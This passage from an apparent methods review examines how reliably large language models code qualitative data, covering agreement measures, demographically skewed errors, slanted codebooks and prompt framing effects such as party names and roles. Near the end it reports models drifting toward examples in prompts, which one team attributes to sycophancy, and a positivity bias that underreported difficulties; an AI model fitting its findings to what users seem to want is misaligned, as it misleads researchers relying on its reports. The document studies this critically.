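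Agreement also depends on which texts people check. *The As-If Machine* (2026) validated a code that the model had given to only 10.3% of responses, so a random sample of 200 would have contained about 20 cases. The researchers drew half their sample at random and enriched the other half with responses the model had marked. Across all 200, kappa was 0.83 between the two human raters, and 0.91 and 0.80 between the model and each of them. The researchers warn that choosing cases by the model's own label can inflate its agreement, and they report the random half separately. A sample made up mostly of responses the model marked can include few that it missed.

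### Measures for open codes and themes

In inductive coding, one coder may write "asking someone who knows your life" and another "loss of personal contact". Someone has to decide whether these are the same code before counting matches.

One method uses a program to compare themes. It turns each theme into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two themes is the cosine of the angle between their lists, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. Bai and Finkelstein (2026), in *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis*, used this method to compare models' themes with the original researchers' themes in three interview studies of patients who had tried home rehabilitation systems. They paired the themes using both the Hungarian method,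 which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and the greedy method, which takes the closest pairs first. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the human themes, with a best average similarity of about 0.89 in each study.

A score of 0.89 is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the similarity between one study's themes and another's. The patients all discussed much the same kind of device, so even badly matched themes may score high. Opus 4.6 also produced the largest sets of themes, which gives each human theme more candidates for a close match. The worst weakness for detecting a slant is that embeddings can place opposites close together. "The app cuts nurses off from their managers" and "The app brings nurses closer to their managers" share a subject and most of their words, and an analyst's expectation might well lead a model to report one as the other.

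Another method compares how two codings group the answers and ignores the wording of the codes. The adjusted Rand index measures how often the codings agree on whether to put each pair of answers together or apart, corrected for chance. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) reports an average of 0.61 between people and GPT-5. The paper finds this reassuringly close to its figure of 0.68 for human coders, but that figure compares people's codes with their own themes, so it doesn't show how well two people agree. The index also can't detect a slanted label. If a person puts forty answers under "flexibility" and a model puts the same forty under "isolation", their groupings match perfectly.

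Coverage is the share of a reference list of codes that another list matches. If people produced twelve codes and the model has a counterpart for nine, its coverage is 75%. Researchers can report the model's unmatched codes separately as novelty, or pool several coders' codes so that no single person's list is treated as complete. Long lists score well on coverage. A model that found the same nine codes and added fifteen about isolation would still score 75%, and its novelty would rise, which might look like insight.

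The remaining option is to have people judge the codes. Hill and colleagues had a researcher rate from 1 to 5 how well each analysis captured the panel's 14 inductive codes. ChatGPT-5 and one of the human analysts averaged 4.07, while Claude 4 Sonnet and the other analyst averaged 3.64. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), a study of software-engineering interviews, experts chose between human and model codes without knowing which were which. They preferred the model's codes 58 times out of 95 and praised them as specific and well formulated, though they also complained of redundancy. Overall results like these can hide differences between easy and hard material. When experts rated codes from six open-source models for *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), the models did better than people on easy sentences and worse on difficult ones.

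Raters who don't know who wrote a code can still be biased by their own beliefs. If they share the analyst's theory, they may judge a fluent code that fits the theory to be the more perceptive one.

### Interviews with Rohingya refugees

In all these comparisons, a model's mistakes would do limited harm if they were spread evenly across everyone interviewed. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) tested whether mistakes were spread evenly in 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child, and the models read English machine translations of the interviews.

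Trained sociologists had developed the codes by reading some transcripts closely and had coded 789 interviews, one question and answer at a time. Some codes distinguish ambitions, which are concrete goals such as becoming a doctor, from aspirations, which are values such as living with dignity. Others record parents' ability to help, including their budget, their knowledge of the steps involved and their reliance on God. Ashwin and colleagues used 19 of these codes.

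They tested three models that are now very old: GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small versions of Meta's Llama 2. The prompt for each code gave a detailed definition and four worked examples with reasons. They compared these models with iQual, a method that some of the same researchers had developed earlier. It trains a small classifier for each code on the sociologists' own coding and then applies it to the remaining interviews. On 200 interviews kept back for testing, iQual was right 96.9% of the time, GPT-3.5 90.9% and the Llama models about 85%. Because the codes were rare, these accuracy figures overstate performance. The average F1 scores were 0.54 for iQual, 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and under 0.3 for both Llama models.

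All three language models applied most codes more often than the sociologists did, but by different amounts for different codes. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, and about three times as common in GPT-3.5's. Someone relying on GPT-3.5 would have concluded that these parents cared far more about secular values than about religious ones.

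Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether the errors depended on who was speaking. For each code, they regressed the model's errors on the family's characteristics, including refugee status, the parent's education and sex, the child's age and sex, income and past trauma. If the errors were random, none of these characteristics should predict them. They predicted iQual's errors for one code out of 19, and the language models' errors for many codes.

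Even model A, whose total was exactly right, could mislead if its errors differed between groups. Suppose that half of the 200 nurses work days and half work nights, and that the human coders mark 30 in each group as expressing distrust. If all 10 of the model's false negatives are day nurses and all 10 of its false positives are night nurses, it reports distrust among 20% of the day nurses and 40% of the night nurses. The overall share is still 30% and kappa is still 0.76, but the difference between the shifts comes entirely from the model's errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the general point that a model with 95% accuracy can still bias later results if its errors are related to the variables under study.

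Something similar happened with the code for low educational ambitions. In the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed these more often than hosts, but GPT-3.5's coding showed no such difference. GPT-3.5's coding did suggest that parents had low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' coding gave no evidence of this.

Ashwin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers who want to use a language model first need a good set of human codes to check for such bias, and that once they have those codes, they may as well train a small model on them. Their trained classifiers led to the same conclusions as the human codes, with smaller margins of error because they could code all the interviews. Having GPT-3.5 write variations of the coded passages as extra training data made little difference.

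The argument about checking is strong and doesn't depend on the age of the models. The comparison with iQual is uneven, because iQual had learned from hundreds of interviews coded by the sociologists, whose coding was also the answer key, while the language models had a definition and four examples. If the sociologists read the refugees' answers with some shared preconception, iQual would have learned it, and the test would have counted it as accuracy. The study also doesn't separate a standing bias from an effect of the prompt, because it used only one prompt for each code.

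The journal version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), keeps the main finding and lists Llama 3 among its keywords. It softens the recommendation slightly, from training a small model is "probably" preferable in the 2023 version to "may be" preferable.

Later work suggests that better models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Soria (2026), in *High Agreement, Different Stories*, compared eight models with human coders on 3,200 survey answers. Agreement with the human consensus was 82 to 97% per category, yet the models assigned 67% more categories to each answer, especially where a category required interpretation. They also agreed less with the human coding for some demographic groups. Differences in the length, clarity or typicality of the groups' answers explained part of this gap, but not all of it. The best models still got the direction of about 80% of the demographic patterns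 right.

The dating study is more encouraging still. Hudde and Taflinger used the codes to predict how respondents reacted to dating profiles, and the results were almost identical regardless of which person or model did the coding. But the study used newer models and easier material, since the answers were in English, came from young Americans, and had a median length of 11 words.

Demographic labels alone can also change a model's interpretations. When *Machine-Assisted Topic Analysis of Large-Scale Health Experience Data* swapped the labels on material about life in the pandemic, the vocabulary and emotional tone of the model's interpretations shifted. The errors in Ashwin and colleagues' study may instead have come from what refugees and hosts said and how they said it.

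### Errors that models share

Having several models code the same texts can catch such errors only if the models make different mistakes. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, tested this on 2,459 human-coded replies to satirical and other news videos on YouTube. They combined four models, including GPT-4o, with five prompts: a direct version of the original codebook, three rewordings of it, and one based on another team's instructions.

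Real data show the same pattern as models A and B. When coding whether a reply was rational, most combinations were 84 or 85% accurate, but the share of replies they marked as rational varied widely. For all but four combinations, that share differed significantly from the human coders' share.

To test whether the models' errors were random, Stolwijk and colleagues simulated 20 coders who each departed from the human codes on a random 15% of the replies. For nearly every reply, at least 13 of the 20 simulated coders matched the human code. With the real models, this was true of only about 80% of the replies. All 20 real codings matched the human code on about a fifth of the replies, compared with about 4% if the errors had been independent.

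Some replies may be easy to code, so the team tried other simulations. The best fit came from simulated coders who all got the easy fifth of the replies right and, on the rest, departed at random from the models' majority answer rather than the human one. The models therefore seem to share a reading of "rational" that differs from the human coders' reading.

Picking the model with the highest F1 didn't reduce bias either. Stolwijk and colleagues measured bias by how far each coding changed the relationship between the type of video and the code. Across all the concepts, a higher F1 was not associated with less bias, and for rationality it was associated with more.

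Some evidence points the other way. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with individual annotators rather than with a consensus. The annotators' demographics had little effect on how often a model agreed with them, and the difficulty of the text mattered much more. But where the models did agree more with one group, it tended to be the same group across models.

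Agreement among models deserves less weight than agreement among people who work separately. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models coded students' survey answers without access to one another's output. The researchers accepted a set of codes directly if all three models gave the same set, which happened for 445 of 756 answers. For the more common codes, the median kappa among the models was 0.88. The researchers say this agreement shows the reliability of the machine coding, not its validity.

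### When the reference coding has the same slant

The discussion so far has treated the human codes as the standard. Suppose two human coders and the model all use the earlier sample definition of ISOLATION, which covers any task that no longer involves another person.

Suppose the human coders mark 90 of the 200 answers under this definition (the numbers are invented). The model also marks 90, with five mismatches in each direction. Agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.90, which reviewers would normally accept. A second model uses a definition that requires the nurse to express some loss of contact. It marks 60 answers, all among the 90 the human coders marked, so its agreement is 85% and its kappa is 0.69. A team choosing by kappa would pick the first model, even though its coding is the slanted one.

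Agreement between a model and human coders can't reveal drift toward the analyst's framing, because both code under the same framing. Detecting drift requires comparing codings made under different framings. If a slanted definition in the shared codebook raises the model's count for a code, it raises the human coders' count by the same amount, so the effect doesn't appear as disagreement. High agreement does show that the codebook is clear enough for different coders to follow, but clear definitions can still be slanted.

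This arrangement is normal practice. For *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), two authors drafted codebooks from 20 survey responses, merged them and tested the result on 30 more. Krippendorff's alpha between them was 0.87 for one question and 0.89 for the other. With Claude Opus 4.7 added as a third coder, it was 0.82 and 0.84. The two human coders had written the codebook and Claude had it in its prompt, so these figures don't show whether another team would have defined the categories the same way.

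Comparing a model with human coders is more informative about framing when the coders have not seen the framing. If the sentence about expected distrust appears only in the model's prompt, its effect can show up as extra false positives. The human analysts in the focus-group study were nearly in this position because they did not know the project's background. The project was about an AI tool, and when the analysts and the models created their own codes, the models' analyses emphasized AI more, even for passages that had little to do with it. But Hill and colleagues did not vary the framing, so the emphasis may have come from the prompt or from a general tendency of the models to write about AI.

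Not every mismatch is the model's mistake. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) examined a sample of mismatches and found that the most common causes were insufficiently defined codes and annotations that departed from the coding scheme. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) suggests correcting the reference coding where the model's reading proves better. This can fix real oversights, but the revised reference is no longer independent of the model.

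*Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) does not treat human consensus as the standard. An expert compared codes that five models and three people had assigned to messages written by school educators, without knowing the source of each code. The expert preferred the human coding 51.5% of the time and the model coding 48.5%, a difference that was not significant. For several codes, the expert sided with the models even though the human coders agreed with one another. The paper suggests that the human coders agreed because they shared a conservative bias, a reluctance to apply codes. A blind expert can expose that kind of bias, but this expert was judging how well the coders had applied a 72-item codebook, so coding that faithfully followed a slanted definition would still pass.

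## With a fixed codebook, does the framing of the prompt change the codes?

Several teams have tested this by keeping the texts and the codebook the same, changing something else in the prompt, and comparing the codes. Their results seem to conflict at first. Telling a recent model that it was an expert economist made no detectable difference to how well it coded. But when somewhat older models coded political statements, adding a party's name to the sentence changed the codes considerably.

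### Roles and task descriptions

*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. It tested whether codebooks written for human coders also work as prompts, using three from experimental economics, where volunteers exchange messages while playing simple games. One codebook separates promises from empty talk in a game about paying into a common pot. The other two rate how strategically a player is thinking, one in a voting game and one in coordination games. Both use level-k theory, in which a level 0 player doesn't reason about the other players, and a player at any higher level responds to players one level below.

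Çelebi and Penczynski kept only the messages that two human coders had coded the same way. That left 1,494 utterances for the promise task, 493 messages from the voting game and 851 from the coordination games. In March and April 2026 they sent about 703,000 requests to four models: GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and a large and a small version of Qwen 3.5, which anyone can download.

They varied each part of the prompt separately. The content ranged from one-line descriptions of the categories to the codebook's full text, with or without its worked examples. The format ranged from headings and bullet points to plain text. They also added or removed a role, such as "behavioral economist with expertise in level-k reasoning", and a general task description that named the kind of game.

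The content made by far the most difference. For GPT 5.4, agreement with the human codes was as follows:

| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line descriptions | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Full codebook, no examples | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Full codebook with examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

The definitions added little for promises, presumably because GPT 5.4 can recognise them fairly well without a codebook. The 21 worked examples added 14 points, perhaps because they showed what these particular coders counted as a promise. Level-k theory is more specialised, and the model needed the written rules. With the full codebook and examples, the other three models reached between 68% and 87%, depending on the task.

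When the prompt held the full codebook without examples, adding a role alone had no significant effect on any of the four models. Naming the kind of game raised GPT 5.4's agreement by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 points on the coordination games, but had no significant effect on the voting game.

With one-line descriptions, the results were less stable. Çelebi and Penczynski made nine comparisons per model, adding the role, the task description or both to the prompt on each of the three tasks. With these additions, the small Qwen model did significantly better in four of the nine comparisons, and the large one did significantly worse in four.

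Other changes to a full codebook had little effect on GPT 5.4 either. Çelebi and Penczynski padded the text with irrelevant material, left in the payment instructions for human coders, and translated the prompt into Turkish or German and back. Letting the model reason at length before answering also made no significant difference with the full codebook. With one-line descriptions, it helped on two tasks but lowered the model's score on the voting game by 11.5 points. They advise putting much more time into the codebook's content than into roles and phrasing.

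That is good advice for getting accurate codes, but the experiment is weaker evidence about drift toward the analyst's view. Çelebi and Penczynski use "framing" to mean the role and the task description, neither of which contained a hypothesis or hinted at which category the researchers hoped to find. A behavioural economist has no obvious reason to prefer level 1 to level 2. In the rota study, the equivalent would be "You are an experienced qualitative researcher", which doesn't suggest a finding the way "You are a specialist in how technology damages workplace relations" does.

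Çelebi and Penczynski also measured accuracy, which can stay the same while codes drift. If a role made GPT 5.4 relabel 40 utterances from empty talk to promises, 20 correctly and 20 wrongly, accuracy would not change, but the share of promises would rise by 2.7 percentage points. McNemar's test, which they applied to right and wrong answers, would not detect this shift.

The threshold for significance was also strict (p < 0.001), which is sensible with so many comparisons but can miss small effects. If a new prompt changed whether the model was right on 10% of the 851 coordination messages, the newly correct codes would have to outnumber the newly wrong ones by 31, or 3.6 percentage points, to count as a significant improvement.

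The choice of messages is a more serious limit here. Çelebi and Penczynski kept only those on which two people agreed, which removed many of the unclear ones. The promise task must have had quite a few, since Krippendorff's alpha between the two coders was only 0.48 before they resolved their disagreements. If framing mainly affects ambiguous texts, this selection would hide much of its effect. Interviews are also far more varied than this material, which Çelebi and Penczynski call a best case because players write within fixed rules and use a narrow vocabulary.

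Roles had less predictable effects in a study of political texts. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, gave six open-weight models four coding tasks. The models judged how far speakers in EU Council debates approved of a proposal, how near or distant speeches in the European Parliament made climate change seem, whether newspaper articles portrayed the US economy as good or bad, and what speeches in New Zealand's parliament were about. The team froze the codebooks before testing so nobody could adjust them to suit a model. In one condition, they began the prompt by telling the model it was an expert political scientist and experienced annotator.

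On average, this barely changed accuracy, but some individual results changed a lot. DeepSeek R1 and GPT OSS improved somewhat, while Llama 3.1's F1 score on the climate task fell from 0.57 to 0.23.

Some of this variation may be noise between runs, because McLaren and colleagues ran each condition once, with the models' usual randomness switched on, and the last step of the climate task applied to only about 45 sentences. But a fall of 0.34 is hard to explain that way. The choice of models may matter more. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024 and the newest of the six from August 2025, and all six ran in a compressed form. This fits Çelebi and Penczynski's finding that GPT 5.4 was steadier than the Qwen models, although Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, is not especially small.

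This role didn't favour any code either, so the fall in F1 shows that an apparently harmless sentence can worsen a model's coding, but not that the model moved toward anyone's expectation. McLaren and colleagues recommend giving the model the same codebook as the human coders and not revising it, because every revision made to improve agreement risks fitting the prompt to the sample.

### Party names on political statements

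A party's name, unlike a general statement of expertise, gives the coder an idea of what to expect. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, had already tested this on people. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, removed anything that identified the party, then attached one of four party names at random, or none. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might be changed to begin "We Greens", or to name the far-right Freedom Party. Ten coders judged whether each statement was positive or negative about immigration, or neutral or unclear.

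The coders judged statements more positively under the Greens' name and more negatively under the Freedom Party's. The abstract states the opposite for the Freedom Party, apparently by mistake, since a later reanalysis of the same data shows more negative codes. The names of the two mainstream parties, the Social Democrats and the People's Party, had no detectable effect. The coders seem to have relied on party names mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

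Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The models got the human coders' instructions, which briefly explained what counts as positive and negative. A person can hardly judge the same sentence afresh five times, but each model could code all 200 statements under all four names and without a name, starting a new session every time. Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran everything ten times. Most models were very consistent between runs, so rerun noise cannot account for the differences below, which are estimated changes in percentage points compared with no party name:

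| Party named | Positive codes | Negative codes |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 | +17.2 |

By these estimates, the models would code the same statements as positive about 30 percentage points more often under the Greens' name than under the Freedom Party's. The name of the centre-right People's Party had a small negative effect, which was significant only when the analysis allowed for differences between statements.

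The models also reacted more strongly than people. In the human experiment, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive code by 22 points. The comparable figure for the models is about 46 points, the estimated increase for a statement of average leaning (from about 14% to 60%). The 13.9 in the table is lower because it averages over all the statements, including many that are so clear that a party name makes little difference.

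The journal version, *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), reports that the effect remained when the prompt told the models to ignore party labels. A researcher who wants to avoid the effect would therefore do better to remove the names than to tell the models to ignore them. Adding a name was most likely to change the code of statements that the models had coded as neutral without one. This matches the human result, and it is why the absence of unclear messages from the economics experiment matters.

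A party's name is evidence if the aim is to work out what the party meant. One statement proposed an annual assessment of how many immigrants Austria needs and with what qualifications. Without a party name, the models coded it as neutral and the human coders coded it as negative, possibly because the coders knew that Austrian politicians who oppose immigration often talk about numbers and types of immigrants. But if the aim is to compare how parties write about immigration, using their names makes the comparison partly circular, because the names produce some of the difference between the parties. In the rota study, a note such as "resigned in June" could likewise produce part of any link between distrust and resignation.

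Party names are still only a partial test of framing drift, because nobody told the models what result the researchers expected. The models had presumably learned from their training text what Greens and Freedom Party politicians tend to say, and they applied it to the statement. This shows that a hint about the likely answer can change the codes even when the text and instructions stay the same. These results leave open whether a hint from the analyst has the same effect.

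All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes in the table shouldn't be assumed to apply to current models. The effect could be weaker in a newer model, which may be better at following an instruction to judge only the sentence, or stronger, because the model may also know more about Austrian parties.

### Famous backers

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* tested the effect of naming an investor instead of a party. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of two clothing businesses, an online boutique for children and a sustainable label for millennials, and asked it, as an investor, which was more likely to succeed. They added the sentence "Peter Thiel backs this model", or the same sentence with the name of Elon Musk or one of the researchers, whom the model was unlikely to know. The result with either famous name differed by about 13 points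 from the result with the researcher's name. The two famous names had almost the same effect.

The researchers interpret this as a halo effect, in which fame raises the rating of the endorsed business. But the sentence, as printed, doesn't make clear which of the two businesses "this model" is, so the direction of the shift is hard to check. They ran each version 20 times in August 2025, always on the same pair of descriptions. This can show that a shift is larger than rerun noise for that pair, but not that it would occur with other pairs. The model was also making a forecast without a codebook. A start-up funded by Peter Thiel may well be more likely to succeed, so taking his name into account is not clearly an error, though it would be if the task were to code what the description says.

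In the same series of tests, the result changed by 85 points when the model answered as an environmental activist instead of as the founder. Moving the words about the investor's viewpoint to the end of the question gave results 8 to 28 points away from those of the other wordings. In the economics experiment, by contrast, paraphrasing the full codebook changed accuracy by less than one point when the prompt had no examples.

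These figures measure different things, and the tasks also differed in how much the prompt left open. The codebooks in Çelebi and Penczynski's study explained how to recognise each category. The business question didn't define success or specify what evidence to use, so the model had to find a standard elsewhere. The phrase "From your viewpoint as an environmental activist" nearly supplies one. In that case, the role changes the question as well as the framing, and a cooperative coder would answer differently.

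### Detailed rules can carry a slant of their own

Together, the results suggest that a detailed codebook reduces the influence of the rest of the prompt. If the only instruction is "code for distrust", the model has to decide whether a phone call to the ward counts, and a role or a name in the prompt may affect that decision. If the codebook has a rule about phone calls, the role or name is less likely to change the code.

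This is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it for cues that suggest an answer. The party experiment used short definitions and older models, while the economics experiment used long codebooks and no such cues. To test whether detailed rules protect against the influence of a party's name, the same model would have to code the same statements under a short and a long codebook, each with and without names. The stability of GPT 5.4 with full instructions may not carry over to codebooks with one line per code. Çelebi and Penczynski warn that many social-science codebooks are closer to their sparse prompts than to their full ones.

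Detailed rules can also be slanted themselves, like the earlier entry for ISOLATION, and a model that follows them well passes the slant on consistently. Suppose the analyst of the rota study wants a code called UNFAIRNESS and is choosing between two definitions:

- **Narrow:** the nurse says that the app favours some staff over others.
- **Broad:** the nurse mentions not getting the shift or leave they wanted.

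Both are clear, and two careful coders would seldom disagree about either. Here is how they apply to five invented answers:

| Answer | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| "Part-timers never get Fridays off now." | Yes | Yes |
| "It turned down my leave for the wedding." | No | Yes |
| "I asked for nights and got days again." | No | Yes |
| "Same rules for everyone at last, even when I lose out." | No | Yes |
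| "I do it all in my tea break." | No | No |

One nurse in five counts as reporting unfairness under the narrow definition and four in five under the broad one, including one who praises the app for being fair.

A capable model would probably return the same codes for these answers whether the prompt described it as an economist or a nurse, and whether the codebook used bullet points or paragraphs. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest treating this stability as a sign that a prompt is well specified. It is a useful check for vagueness, but the broad definition would pass it as easily as the narrow one, because it tests only whether the rules determine the codes, not whether the rules are good.

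If the analyst called the code REFUSED REQUEST, the broad definition would be harmless and four out of five would be a fair count. Combining a broad definition with a strong label is misleading, because most readers will see "80% reported unfairness" and never open the codebook. An analyst can do this in good faith. Someone who already thinks the app is unfair may see every refusal as unfair, and the broad definition will then seem like a practical way to tell the model what to look for.

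In the economics experiment, replacing one-line descriptions with the full codebook raised GPT 5.4's agreement on the voting game by 34 points, so the rules must have changed the codes of at least a third of the messages. Worked examples can matter as much, as the promise task showed. If all the examples of an unclear kind of answer get the code, the model will probably give it to similar answers too. Çelebi and Penczynski varied how detailed the rules were, not which interpretation they favored, so their results suggest that slanted rules could change many codes but don't measure that effect.

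Researchers often, and legitimately, write code definitions with a hypothesis in mind. *Scaling hermeneutics* (Dunivin, 2025) describes a project on how New York Times articles from 1970 to 2023 portrayed the scholar and activist W. E. B. Du Bois. The researchers developed their codes to explore particular hypotheses, some formed before they started reading. They later reworked the definitions so a model could apply them. GPT-4's kappa against the human coding was above 0.6 for eight of the nine codes.

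The code Social/Political Advocacy covers passages that mention or imply activism, advocacy or critique. Dunivin notes that Du Bois's scholarship is hard to separate from his activism because his theories had such strong political implications. Because the definition includes "imply", a passage about one of his books could count as advocacy, but it might not if the definition required an explicit mention. Either choice is defensible, but they could give different pictures of how the newspaper remembered Du Bois, and, as with ISOLATION, the kappa would not show the difference.

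If the codebook is published, anyone who applies its broad definition of UNFAIRNESS to a handful of answers by hand will soon find the nurse who was praising the app. The effect of a party's name is harder to spot, because each code can look reasonable until the same statement is recoded without the name.

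## When the model names the themes itself, do they follow the framing?

With a fixed codebook, framing can only affect whether the model applies each code to an answer. When an analyst asks for themes instead, the model also selects which remarks matter, names the themes and drops the rest. Omissions are then especially hard to notice, because nothing in the output marks a theme that the model never proposed. If a codebook contains UNFAIRNESS and the model never applies it, the results at least show a zero.

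*On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (2025), a paper on combining findings from several studies, predicts that biases from a model's training will matter more as the work becomes more interpretive. The effect of the analyst's framing could plausibly grow in the same way, but this needs testing.

### One answer, three research questions

Here is another invented answer from the rota study:

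> "I asked for the Thursday off for my dad's scan and it said no. So I rang Priya, she took my shift, and we put the swap through the app afterwards. It's fine with that if you both press accept. Daft, really. But in the old days I'd have had to tell Maureen what the scan was for, in the middle of the ward."

Three ordinary research questions would lead to three different themes:

| Research question | Theme | What the theme leaves out |
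|---|---|---|
| What do nurses do when the app refuses a request? | Nurses get round refusals by helping one another | Not having to explain the scan to Maureen |
| How has the app changed what nurses tell their managers? | Nurses can keep family matters private | The refusal |
| How do nurses fit caring for relatives around their shifts? | Looking after family depends on favours | The comparison with the old system |

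The nurse's words support all three themes, but someone who read only the second would think well of the app, and someone who read only the first probably wouldn't. None of the questions states an expected result, so these differences are the ordinary effect of a lens. A theme such as "The app cuts nurses off from one another" would have less support, because Priya's help counts against it.

The drift formula requires fixed codes, but open extraction produces new theme names on every run. One solution is to collect the themes from all the runs and code them with a fixed list, ideally without knowing which prompt produced each theme. Drift is then again the difference between two shares.

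The most direct test would give a model the same interviews under two prompts, one saying the team expects to find that the app isolated nurses and the other that it brought them closer. Searches of the arXiv preprint server and the web found no trial that states opposing hypotheses before inductive coding, but they did not cover PubMed, the main index of medical research, so one may exist there. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) did compare opposing instructions, telling Claude Opus 4.7 either to presume that a published claim was robust or to act as a sceptical reviewer, and found no clear difference. But the model was redoing statistical analyses, so the result applies to themes only by analogy.

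### What supplied examples do

In the closest available trial, *Scaling In, Not Up?*, Simons (2026) asked GPT-5 to interpret a footnote in Chubin and Moitra's 1975 article on citations. In the footnote, Chubin and Moitra credit Derek Price with introducing a distinction between "references" and "citations", say that Gilbert and Woolgar "reiterated" it, and announce that they will relax it for the time being. This looks like routine credit, but Gilbert argued in 1977 that it could also be a veiled rebuke, because Gilbert and Woolgar had drawn the distinction without crediting Price.

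GPT-5 got the full text of the article and of both cited works, and had to propose five different interpretations of what the footnote was doing. One version of the prompt had no examples. Another included examples of hidden purposes that suited this footnote, such as muting a critic or rewriting an idea's history. A third had examples that suited it badly, such as mocking a work with excessive praise or pointing students to introductory reading. Simons also varied whether the prompt prescribed a four-step procedure, and ran each of the six combinations 15 times. That produced 450 interpretations, which Simons coded for 21 recurring ideas. These are the shares for five of them:

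| What the footnote does, according to GPT-5 | No examples | Well-suited examples | Poorly suited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays down Gilbert and Woolgar's discussion | 13% | 22% | 13% |
| Points readers to sources for learning | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Appeals to the journal's reviewers | 3% | 3% | 12% |
| Justifies relaxing the distinction | 51% | 46% | 42% |
| Heads off criticism | 23% | 25% | 23% |

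The teaching interpretation is the clearest case of steering. It appeared eight times, always after examples that mentioned students, although Simons finds it a strained reading of the footnote. Most of the shifts are modest, and some common ideas hardly changed. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because twelve of the 63 average effects Simons estimated stood out, and chance alone would produce about three.

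After the well-suited examples, GPT-5 also more often used terms from them, such as "genealogy" and "slippage". In an interview study, a reader might mistake a borrowed word in a theme's name for something the participants said.

This evidence concerns one footnote in a scholarly article, and Simons wrote the examples and coded the interpretations. The prompts asked for interpretations that complicated the obvious one, which encourages strained readings. The examples showed the model what kinds of answer were possible but did not indicate which one the analyst expected. Still, this is controlled evidence that a recent model's open-ended interpretations can shift toward suggestions in the prompt.

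Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026) had noticed something similar in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*. They analysed 167 interviews about diabetes care at 12 community health centres in the United States to improve a programme for such centres. The coding was deductive, with 19 broad codes such as team-based care, but the model wrote its own summary points under each code, so it had some of the freedom of open extraction.

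The researchers broke the codes into 177 narrower questions. For each question, a search program retrieved relevant excerpts and GPT-4o turned them into three to five points, each with a quote. Several questions included examples of what the researchers expected to find, and the team saw that the answers stuck too closely to these examples. They called this example bias and thought it was probably due to sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to want. They also saw a positivity bias, with answers that dwelt on what the centres were doing and underreported the difficulties.

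In response, they asked each question that had examples a second time without the examples, and added a matching question about barriers. A script then combined the answers, merged points that used the same quote, and checked the quotes against the transcripts.

The paper gives figures for time but not for either bias. In a separate task, two researchers summarised practices across the centres 30% and 55% faster when they had the model's output. For the interviews, one researcher took 20 hours to code three transcripts by hand for four codes, and the team estimated from this that covering all the sites and codes would take 93 working weeks.

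Ronaghi and colleagues also compared assisted and manual coding on six interviews and four codes. They judged the differences similar to those between two researchers with different perspectives. The human's coding focused more on relationships between people, and the model's more on structures and processes. None of these comparisons tests whether the examples changed the answers. The team could test that with its existing output by counting how many points resemble an example when the question contains it and when it doesn't.

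Sycophancy is also only one possible cause. The search program used the same questions, so an example in a question may have changed which excerpts GPT-4o received. If a question about technology mentions text reminders, the search will tend to find passages about text reminders, and a faithful summary of them will look like example bias. To separate the two causes, the team would have to keep the excerpts fixed and vary only the question given to the model.

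Asking twice is still a sensible precaution, since it can recover material that the model left out because of the examples. But merging the two sets of answers keeps any weak points that the examples produced. The question about barriers has a similar limitation, because it encourages the model to find them. The combined list should be more complete, but the number of successes and difficulties in it is a poor measure of how common each was.

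The researchers mostly used the list to find quotes, and often went back to the transcripts. They also used it to check their hypotheses from fieldwork that staff retention was a widespread problem and that few centres assigned patients to particular clinicians in the way the standard definition requires. The output confirmed both. They may well have been right, but without a measurement of example bias, readers can't tell how much the questions contributed to that result.

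### The analyst's identity and the interviewee's

An analyst may also give the model an identity. Zhu and colleagues varied this in their study of 21 Black men who had survived violent injuries. The prompt described the model as an anthropologist, an African American Studies anthropologist or a Black anthropologist. It described the subject as either the experiences of gun violence survivors or the experiences of Black men as gun violence survivors. The team used two small Llama models, with one billion and eight billion parameters, and ran them on university servers to protect the interviews.

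Three human coders had arrived at 11 final codes. For each run, the team measured how many of the 11 had a close match among the model's codes, and what share of the model's codes matched anything in the human coding. A program identified the matches by comparing embeddings.

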